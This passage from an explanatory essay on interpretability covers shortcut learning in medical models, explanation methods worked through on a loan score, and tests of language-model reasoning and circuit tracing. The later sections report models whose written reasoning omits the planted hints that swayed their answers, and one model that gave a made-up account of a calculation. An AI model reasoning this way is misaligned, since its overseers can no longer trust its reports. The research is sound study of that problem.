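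The older network therefore seems to have depended mainly on small parts of objects. Whether that is a shortcut depends on how the network is used. Elephant skin is a reasonable clue to an elephant, and relying on it is a problem only if the network must work where the clue is missing or misleading.

### Medical models in 2026

Current models' answers still do not depend enough on the evidence. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models that accept both pictures and text. They took 219 medical images, each with a visible abnormality such as a bowel polyp, and used software to replace the abnormality with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the abnormality alone. They asked the same question about each version,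 such as whether the image contained a polyp.

The models were right on 83% to 89% of the images with an abnormality, which would look respectable in an ordinary test. After the abnormality was erased, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of the images. None reported a finding on a blank grey image, so they were not answering from the question alone. They may have relied on the surrounding anatomy or on traces left by the editing. Incomplete editing cannot be the whole explanation, because specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erasures they checked, and the models still reported the finding in 43% of their answers about those 20.

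Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased abnormalities. But on 103 pairs of unedited images, each showing the same patient's bowel with and without a polyp, it did no better than the model they started from. Training for a particular test can improve a model's score without removing the weakness the test was meant to measure.

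*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applied an explanation method to a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the most important concepts the method found was "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Like chest drains, these show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

Finding information about the hospital inside a model is weaker evidence that its accuracy depends on that information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue. A classifier could identify the source hospital from UNI's internal outputs with an AUC of 0.948. After Zhang removed most of this information, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell to 0.579, but the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982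 to 0.961. Most of the accuracy evidently did not depend on recognising the hospital.

### What exposed the shortcuts

The table shows how each problem was discovered and gives a judgement on whether external validation with ordinary, unedited data would have revealed it.

| Problem | What exposed it | Would external validation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grass beside the road | Failure on a new stretch of road | Yes |
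| Hospital identity in X-rays | Scores for separate hospitals, and an experiment | Yes |
| Asthma | Readable rules, helped by luck | Probably not |
| Chest pain and lung disease | An interpretable model | Probably not |
| Source tag on horse pictures | Heatmaps | Probably |
| Blue borders on aeroplanes | Automatic sorting of heatmaps | Probably not |
| Dependence on texture or small parts | Specially made images | Probably not |
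| Findings reported after erasure | Specially edited images | Not reliably |
| Wires on chest X-rays | An explanation method | Probably not |

Tests exposed four of the nine problems, and readable models or explanation methods exposed the other five. These nine are not a fair sample, because researchers who develop explanation methods tend to publish the cases where their methods succeed, and the table cannot include shortcuts that nobody has found.

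The third column is more informative. Better testing is enough to catch a shortcut that is specific to one place, even if nobody knows what the network is using. Zech and colleagues did not need to know about the metal tokens to see that the pooled score was inflated. But when a shortcut comes from medical practice, the same pattern appears in many hospitals, and a model can pass the tests at all of them. Someone then has to suspect that particular pattern, and in most of these cases the suspicion came from a readable model or an explanation.

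Even so, the explanations were not enough on their own. It took a doctor's knowledge to recognise that the asthma rule was dangerous, and an edited photograph to prove that the tag mattered. Researchers found the asthma problem in a separate, readable model trained on the same patients, without looking inside the neural network. A hospital could use such a model to check its data and still choose a neural network for the predictions, but the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that the readable model missed. That concern led the researchers in the 1990s to set their neural networks aside.

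## How do methods that explain a network's decision work, and are they reliable?

The heatmap that exposed the source tag on horse photographs is one kind of post-hoc explanation. Five of the best-known methods for producing such explanations can give different results for the same decision, even when the model is simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a bank scores the risk of lending to someone as 3*a* − 2*b*, where *a* is the number of payments the applicant missed last year and *b* is the number of years in the current job. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 1. An applicant with two missed payments and one year in the job scores 6 − 2 = 4, so the bank refuses the loan. Anyone can read this model directly, so it is easy to see what each explanation method adds or leaves out.

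### Sensitivity and relevance

Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each input. The importance of input *i* is the size of the slope:

*R*ᵢ = |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|.

For the loan score, this gives 3 for missed payments and 2 for years in the job. Backpropagation can calculate the same kind of slopes for a deep network. Because the formula drops the sign, the 2 does not show that more years in the job lower the risk. Samek and colleagues use a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers to show another drawback. Sensitivity can be high at the flowers because changing those pixels could reveal more of the bird, even though the flowers did not make the network answer "rooster".

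Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output itself. It starts from the score of 4 and works backwards, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution, which is the input multiplied by its weight. In a deep network, it repeats this at every layer. A unit or input *j* receives

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ [*x*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / (Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ + *ε*)] · *R*ₖ,

where *R*ₖ is the relevance of unit *k* in the layer above, *x*ⱼ is the output of *j*, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight between them, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With *ε* at zero, missed payments get 6/4 of the score of 4, which is 6, and years in the job get −2/4 of it, which is −2. The two add up to 4, as they must under this rule.

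Other sharing rules also preserve the total. One handles positive and negative contributions separately, doubling the share of the positive ones and subtracting a single share for the negative ones. It gives 8 and −4, which add up to 4. Nothing in the loan model is a reason to prefer one pair of numbers over the other.

### Imitating the model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. To explain how a program classified a text, LIME deletes words at random, records the program's answer for each altered text, and fits a simple weighted sum *g* to the answers. It chooses the weights that minimise

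Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where *f*(*z*) is the model's output for the altered text *z*, and *π*(*z*) is larger for texts that resemble the original. A limit on the number of words in *g* keeps the explanation short. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

LIME can switch the two facts about the loan applicant on and off, setting a fact to zero when it is off. The model then outputs 4 with both facts on, 6 with only missed payments, −2 with only years in the job, and 0 with neither. A weighted sum with weights of 6 for missed payments and −2 for years in the job fits all four outputs exactly. If LIME makes small changes to the numbers instead, the best weights are the slopes, which are 3 for missed payments and −2 for years in the job.

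A deep network is not a weighted sum, so the result also depends on how far from the original LIME samples. For the rectifier, max(*z*, 0), at *z* = 0.1, samples very close to 0.1 are all positive and give a slope of 1, while samples spread evenly from about −10 to 10 give a slope of about a half. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular for any weighted sum to imitate, even near the original, and suggest reporting how well the imitation fits. They considered LIME fairly robust to chance in the sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that people should not overlook.

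### Sharing out the score fairly

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a solution from game theory to the problem of dividing a team's winnings among its members. Members join one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives the average amount that their arrival adds. These averages are called Shapley values. For a model with *M* inputs, the value of input *i* is

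*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] · (*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)),

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only those inputs are known.

If we set unknown inputs to zero, the loan model's two inputs get contributions of 6 and −2 in either order. Averaging matters when inputs interact. If the score were *a* × *b*, it would be 2 with both inputs known and 0 with only one, so the second input added would get all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each input 1.

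Most models cannot accept a blank, so missing facts must be replaced with baseline values, and the choice of baseline can change the explanation completely. SHAP normally compares an applicant with the average one. If the average applicant missed one payment and has spent three years in the job, their risk score is 3 − 6 = −3. The refused applicant's extra missed payment adds 3 and their shorter time in the job adds 4, bringing the score to 4. It is therefore correct to say that one year in the job raised the score by 4 compared with the average applicant, and also that it lowered the score by 2 compared with a baseline of zero.

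Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the method has fixed what stands in for missing inputs, only one way of adding up contributions has three properties:

- The contributions add up to the model's output.
- Missing inputs get nothing.
- If a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its value does not fall.

This is a good argument for Shapley values over other ways of dividing a score, but it does not determine which baseline to use. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of entries. A form with 20 entries has more than a million, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. They often fill in the missing entries as if facts such as age and income were unrelated, which can produce applicants unlike any real person.

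### Finding the nearest different outcome

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation, which gives no scores, as a statement of how the output would have differed if certain inputs had been different and the rest the same. For instance, if the loan applicant had missed one payment instead of two, the applicant would have scored 1 and the bank would have approved the loan.

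To find such a statement, a program leaves the model's weights alone and searches for a new input *x*′ that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *y*′ is the desired output, *d* is the distance from the original input *x*, and *λ* sets how much reaching *y*′ matters. The program raises *λ* until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data, then adding up the results. This distance favours explanations that change only a few inputs.

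The choice of distance can change which counterfactual the program reports. Two missed payments and two and a half years in the job would also give a score of 1. If both facts have a typical spread of 1, the distance is 1 for removing a missed payment and 1.5 for the longer time in the job, so the program reports the missed payment. If years in the job have a spread of 3, the second distance falls to 0.5 and the program reports the job instead. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

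The search for a counterfactual, the nearest input that gets a different answer, is nearly the same as the search that made AlexNet label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. For a photograph, the counterfactual may be the same photograph with speckle too faint to see, which explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals would need more research before anyone could rely on them for images. Counterfactuals work better for forms with a few meaningful entries.

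Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network treated them differently because of it. Those for white students did not change race, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual describes only one way to change the result.

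| Method | Missed payments | Years in job | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 3 | 2 | How strongly the score reacts to a small change |
| Relevance propagation, simple rule | 6 | −2 | How the score of 4 divides between the inputs |
| LIME, facts switched on and off | 6 | −2 | The weighted sum that best imitates the model nearby |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 6 | −2 | What moved the score from 0 to 4 |
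| Shapley values, average applicant | 3 | 4 | What moved the score from −3 to 4 |
| Counterfactual | 1 instead of 2 | Unchanged | A change that would bring the score down to 1 |

All six results are correct for this model. Describing missed payments only as "important" would hide the differences between them. An applicant who wants to know what to do next needs different information from an engineer looking for a fault. Methods that agree on the loan score can also give different results in a deep network.

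### Testing heatmaps by damaging pictures

Researchers can only test indirectly whether an explanation of a deep network's decision is faithful. In their 2017 paper arguing for explanations, Samek and colleagues did this by damaging the input. They ran GoogLeNet on 5,040 ImageNet pictures and used two methods, sensitivity analysis and relevance propagation, to rank the parts of each picture by importance. They then replaced 9-by-9-pixel patches with random values, starting with the highest ranked, and tracked the network's score for its original answer. The score should fall quickly if a method has identified the pixels that matter. It fell much faster with relevance propagation than with sensitivity analysis. The same happened with a network that sorted 4,154 documents by topic when they deleted the highest-ranked words first.

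Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had introduced this test for colour images. They measured the average drop,

(1/(*L* + 1)) · Σₖ (*f*(*x*⁰) − *f*(*x*ᵏ)),

where *x*⁰ is the original picture, *x*ᵏ is the picture after *k* replacements, and the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *L*. They replaced up to 100 patches, or 15.7% of each picture, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Relevance propagation did best on all three photograph collections, and the reverse method that Zeiler and Fergus had used to visualise AlexNet came second. On one collection of scenes, sensitivity analysis did worse than choosing patches at random. The researchers suggest that this was because the network had been trained on a different collection, which made its slopes unreliable on these pictures.

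These results favour relevance propagation, but the researchers had helped to invent it, and the test has limits. It depends only on the order in which a method ranks the patches, so on the loan model, scores of 6 and −2 would do as well as scores of 8 and −4. Random patches also make a photograph unlike anything in the training data, which may cause part of the drop, although comparing each method with a random order helps to correct for this. Sensitivity analysis is also at a disadvantage, because it measures the effect of small changes and the test makes large ones.

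### Heatmaps from networks that have learned nothing

A heatmap can look convincing because it highlights the object in the picture, whether or not the network used that object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained ImageNet network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change substantially as more layers are randomized.

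Guided backpropagation produced the same heatmaps even when every weight in the network was random. This method works like sensitivity analysis but sets negative values to zero as it passes backward through each rectifier. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without having learned anything about them. The signed slopes behind sensitivity analysis passed the test because they changed when the weights were randomized. So did the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which are coarser and come from a network's last convolutional layer.

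Methods that multiply each slope by the input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all relation to the original almost at once. The outline survives because a pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. This also matters for relevance propagation, whose simple rule is equivalent to multiplying slope by input in networks that use rectifiers and have no added constants, according to a proof that Adebayo and colleagues cite.

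In a second experiment, the team shuffled the labels of the training pictures. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. A doctor could not tell from such a heatmap that the network had learned nothing useful.

Defenders of these methods replied that the pictures made the test too hard to interpret. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce heatmaps that outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit. The heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the network's answer, and looked different from those of a random network.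 Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

This reply shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned on some tasks. It does not undo the ImageNet result, in which heatmaps from trained and random networks looked the same, and a user looking at one picture cannot tell which case applies. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the slopes unmodified during backpropagation gave different results when the weights were randomized. The failure is therefore specific to certain methods and is not a reason to reject every heatmap. However, passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is reliable, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass.

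### Hidden discrimination and misleading numbers

LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, which a dishonest lender can exploit. The lender could program its system to recognise unrealistic applications and score them with a harmless formula, while using race to score real ones. An auditor would then receive an explanation of the harmless formula. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, cites demonstrations from 2020 and 2022 that people can fool both methods to conceal discrimination.

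The survey also describes a 2020 proof by Anders and colleagues as showing that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably tell a fair model from an unfair one. To see why this is difficult, imagine a completely segregated town where everyone from a minority lives in the north and everyone else lives in the south. One model adds 4 points to an applicant's risk for belonging to the minority, and another adds 4 points for living in the north. Both give every real applicant the same score, so a bank could switch from the first model to the second without changing any decisions. Yet accurate explanations would attribute the added points to ethnicity in the first model and to address in the second.

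Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. Certifying fairness is a stronger requirement than finding evidence of unfairness. An auditor can still investigate when an explanation reveals a dependence on race, as it did with the law students, but the absence of race from an explanation is no assurance that the model's reasoning is fair.

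Even without deception, an attribution may not show what would happen if an input changed. Suppose the risk score is 6*a* − 2*a*², where *a* is the only input. The score is 4 at *a* = 2 and 0 at a baseline of zero. Any method whose attributions must add up to the difference has to give *a* a value of 4, whatever the formula does in between. Reducing *a* to 1.5 raises the score to 4.5, though an applicant might reasonably conclude from the attribution that reducing *a* would lower the risk. The slope at *a* = 2 is −2, which shows that a small reduction in *a* raises the score. The attribution is mathematically correct, but it measures the difference from the baseline, which is probably not what the applicant wanted to know.

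### A real fault in a text classifier

Researchers have used the same methods to find faults that accuracy scores did not reveal. Relevance propagation led them to the source tag on horse pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted internet discussion group messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified 94% of its test messages correctly, but LIME showed that one of its answers depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

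The researchers could check this in the data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Removing the headers did not fully solve the problem, because the program then relied on the names of people who posted often. The classifier was an older type, not a neural network, but LIME treats both the same way.

In this case the engineers only needed LIME to give them a suspicion, which they could check by counting words in the data. They would have lost little if the suspicion had been wrong. A person challenging a refused loan usually has neither the data nor the model, and needs evidence about one decision.

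### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular explanation methods cannot show a person that a decision was wrong. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. A lender may refuse someone who would have repaid. Such mistakes are unavoidable because nobody can predict every illness or lost job. The lender may also misjudge the risk indicated by the available facts.

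Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with the recorded facts *x* will repay, and let *τ* be the lowest probability the lender will accept. The lender should approve the loan if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, but it does not know *p*, so it uses a model's estimate *p̂*. A decision is "epistemically" wrong, in the paper's terms, if *p̂* leads to a different answer from *p*. A lender that takes its own standards seriously should reverse such a decision.

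The researchers then use data on 1,000 German borrowers to examine what an explanation can contribute. They trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, and computed counterfactuals for the applicants it refused. One applicant had asked for a loan of 1,344, and according to the counterfactual, the model would have approved a request for 1,382 with everything else the same. It seems absurd that asking for slightly more should help, so the applicant might take this as proof that the refusal was a mistake.

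The two requests are so similar that they should presumably get the same answer, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them. But the counterfactual does not show which, and the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

The paper proves this with a simpler model. Suppose each applicant's true probability of repayment equals a single fact about them, *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. A faulty model estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5. It correctly refuses an applicant at 0.2, whose estimate is 0.4, but wrongly approves one at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. A counterfactual would show the refused applicant that a small increase in *x* reverses the decision, which would expose a real error in the model. However, correcting that error would take the loan away from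 the other applicant and leave the refusal in place.

LIME provides even weaker evidence. For the German applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, meaning that a larger request improved the chance of approval. If a larger request should never improve that chance, some of the model's estimates for similar applicants must be inaccurate, though all of them might still fall on the correct side of the lender's threshold. The researchers reach a similar conclusion about anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model almost always gives the same answer. If those conditions conflict with a sound lending rule, the model makes a wrong decision in at least one case that both cover, but not necessarily about the applicant in question.

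The German loan example is an extreme case. The researchers let the tree grow without limit and chose the applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. A better model would probably produce fewer absurd results. The logical point still holds, because it depends only on the difference between a model being wrong about a similar case and being wrong about this applicant.

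Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. An applicant could show that the lender used incorrect information and that the model would approve the loan with the correct information. A lender that trusts its model should find this argument strong. An applicant could also supply relevant facts that the model never considered. If a program flags a student's work as cheating, for example, the student might produce early drafts and the document's editing history. The researchers prove that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average with additional information than without it, so a decision-maker has good reason to consider such evidence.

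The remaining proposal is to train many equally good models and see whether they agree. If 70 out of 100 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve, the outcome depends partly on an arbitrary choice of model. A model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about that person, since 30 models are wrong if refusal is correct and 70 are wrong if approval is correct. That doesn't mean a refusal already made has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the 70 models that refused may all be right. Disagreement is a good reason to have a person review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically.

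The paper deliberately leaves out discrimination, where a counterfactual can be most useful. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses statements such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". If only race has changed, the statement gives a rejected applicant grounds for a challenge, regardless of who was best qualified for the job. Huang and Grote also set a lower standard of proof. They ask whether the evidence is enough to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is enough to overturn the decision. By the lower standard, the odd result for the German borrower might count too.

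A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change would have altered the decision, but there can be several, and a company that generates them can choose one about work experience and leave out one about race. Checking each characteristic separately may also miss a problem, since a model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of changes takes three tests for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own what-if cases on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend the same kind of access, so that people can find out whether a mistake in their records changed the result.

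## Can language models explain themselves, or be read from the inside?

Researchers designed heatmaps and attribution scores mainly for networks that do one job, such as sorting photographs. General language models now translate, read medical images and advise professionals, and users can ask them for their reasons. Researchers can also use tools that did not exist in 2017 to analyse the numbers inside a model while it runs.

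In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue for asking models to explain themselves, because a conversation can adjust to what a person already knows. But they consider conversation less suitable for high-stakes safety work, because it may leave out important behaviour and relies on the model's cooperation.

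### Testing written reasoning with a planted hint

Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary words, before their final answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The tests on chess and Go moves showed that stated reasons can be fluent but poor, and even good reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

Nobody can compare written reasoning with the whole calculation behind it, so researchers plant one cause that they know about:

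1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10, the rate is 25%. In the other 30, a reader would find an argument for C but no sign that the professor's opinion influenced the answer.

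Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the faithfulness rates they found as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to encourage a full account of how the model reached it.

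Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints given in words changed 10,276 answers. Young judged the reasoning in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 classified whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and separately, a program searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Model | Developer | Faithful, judged by phrases and panel | Faithful, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
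|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Nvidia | 67.4% | 60.9% |
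| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The choice of judge matters most for the professor hint, where the rate is 97.3% by phrases and panel but 53.9% by Sonnet 4. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet 4 often classified it as not presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A reader who sees the opinion mentioned, followed by what looks like an independent argument, could easily misjudge what determined the answer.

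By Sonnet 4's count, the models acknowledged a hint least often (35.5%) when it said they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and most often (79.4%) when it came from a stolen answer key. This is a problem for professional use because ordinary requests rarely contain stolen answers but often contain someone's opinion. If a referral letter suggests a diagnosis and a model agrees, its reasoning may look like an independent second opinion even though it is partly based on the letter's suggestion.

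DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% does not show that the model improved. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may also have changed. Comparisons within Young's study are more reliable. The newer model had the higher rate in both families where Young tested an older and a newer one, DeepSeek and Qwen, while model size made little difference. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a few answers may have switched by chance rather than because of the hint, which would make the models look less faithful than they are.

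Many users see only the final answer. In a rougher count by keywords, 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Some of this gap is expected, since the instructions asked the model to select exactly one answer, and a one-line answer has no room for reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts 10,506 answers influenced by a hint, from 12 open-weight models. Only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of them, and neither the reasoning nor the answer did in 11.8%, so someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

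A high rate on this test does not prove that a model's reasoning is faithful, because the test covers only one known influence and a model that mentions it may misdescribe everything else. Written reasoning can still be useful when the rate is low. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can help people monitor a model if it tends to reveal the behaviour they are worried about.

A model can give an unfaithful account of its reasoning without intending to deceive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when they asked how, described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Inside the network, they found one set of calculations that put the sum near 92 and another that worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. The model had learned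 to explain addition from explanations in its training text but had learned to add through corrections to its weights, and nothing forced its explanation to match its method.

### Splitting activity into features

To find those calculations, the researchers first needed parts of the network with a recognisable meaning, but single neurons rarely have one. Researchers think this is partly because a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them. They call this superposition.

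Suppose two neurons have to represent three topics. Medical text produces the outputs (1, 0), French text (0, 1) and legal text (0.6, 0.8). If the outputs are (0.6, 0.8), the text may be legal, or it may be partly medical and partly French, because both could produce exactly those numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to choose between such descriptions. It converts a list of neuron outputs *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *a*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from these. Engineers train it to minimise

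‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *a*ᵢ,

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list and *λ* sets how heavily active features count against a description. In the example, "legal" alone has a total strength of 1, while "medical and French" has 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The autoencoder therefore prefers "legal". This is a bet that only a few concepts matter at any moment, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Researchers, or another language model, label each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus studied AlexNet's filters in much the same way. As Szegedy and colleagues warned, however, random combinations of units can also seem to have a theme. A more convincing test is to change a feature's strength and see whether the model's output changes as the label predicts.

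### Linking features into a path

A list of active features shows what information is present, but not how the model gets from one step to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that the links between steps are hard to trace because a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A map of the connections therefore becomes too large to use. They explored transcoders, which take a layer's input and predict its output using a few active features.

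Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea into a procedure for explaining one output at a time:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature found at one layer can contribute to every later layer. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. For a particular text, they build a replacement model that uses these features in place of the network's neurons. They copy the attention weights from the original and add a correction wherever the features get a value wrong, so that the final output is identical.
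3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection. A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.3 adds 0.6.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features and other points on the map to a tenth, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They group related features by hand, then strengthen or weaken each group in the original model to test whether the map is right.

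The map is called an attribution graph. It includes the steps between the input and the output, whereas SHAP would only divide the credit for the output among the words of the input.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to find out whether Haiku handles each language separately. They gave it the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language, and these combined with "large" near the end of the computation to produce the right word.

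The team then replaced one ingredient at a time:

- When they swapped the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language.
- When they swapped smallness for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot".
- When they swapped the features that identify the language, it gave the same answer in a different language.

For the first two changes, the new features came from an English sentence but also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the languages share part of the calculation. However, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, so they may have found only part of the mechanism. Of the 27 features they labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three sentences, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. English also seemed to be the default, since the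 shared features had more direct connections to English words.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found similar sharing in models they trained on different mixtures of languages. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to Haiku.

Circuit tracing could in principle diagnose a bad translation. When Google's system translated "unnerved" as the French for "attracted", nobody could tell whether it had encoded the English word wrongly or had encoded it correctly and produced the wrong French word. Different features would be active in the two cases. But one important link in the "small" example depended on the attention weights, which circuit tracing copies without explaining, and a translation error might well arise there.

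The team also described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs on her right side, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the description never named it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model's answer was chest pain. That was a sensible symptom to check for, but the graph did not make clear whether the model was using it to tell two heart conditions apart.

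Circuit tracing can sometimes check a model's written reasoning directly. The researchers asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had got this figure by dividing the suggested answer by 5. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and a wrong hint did not change the result.

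### Coverage, cost and criticism

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a small test model with features in place of its neurons and no corrections, its most likely next word or word fragment matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They excluded cases where the original gave its top prediction a probability above 80%, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

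Training the transcoder takes a lot of computation up front, and each graph then takes skilled work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this work takes a few hours for a text of only tens of words, and a patient's record or a loan file can contain thousands.

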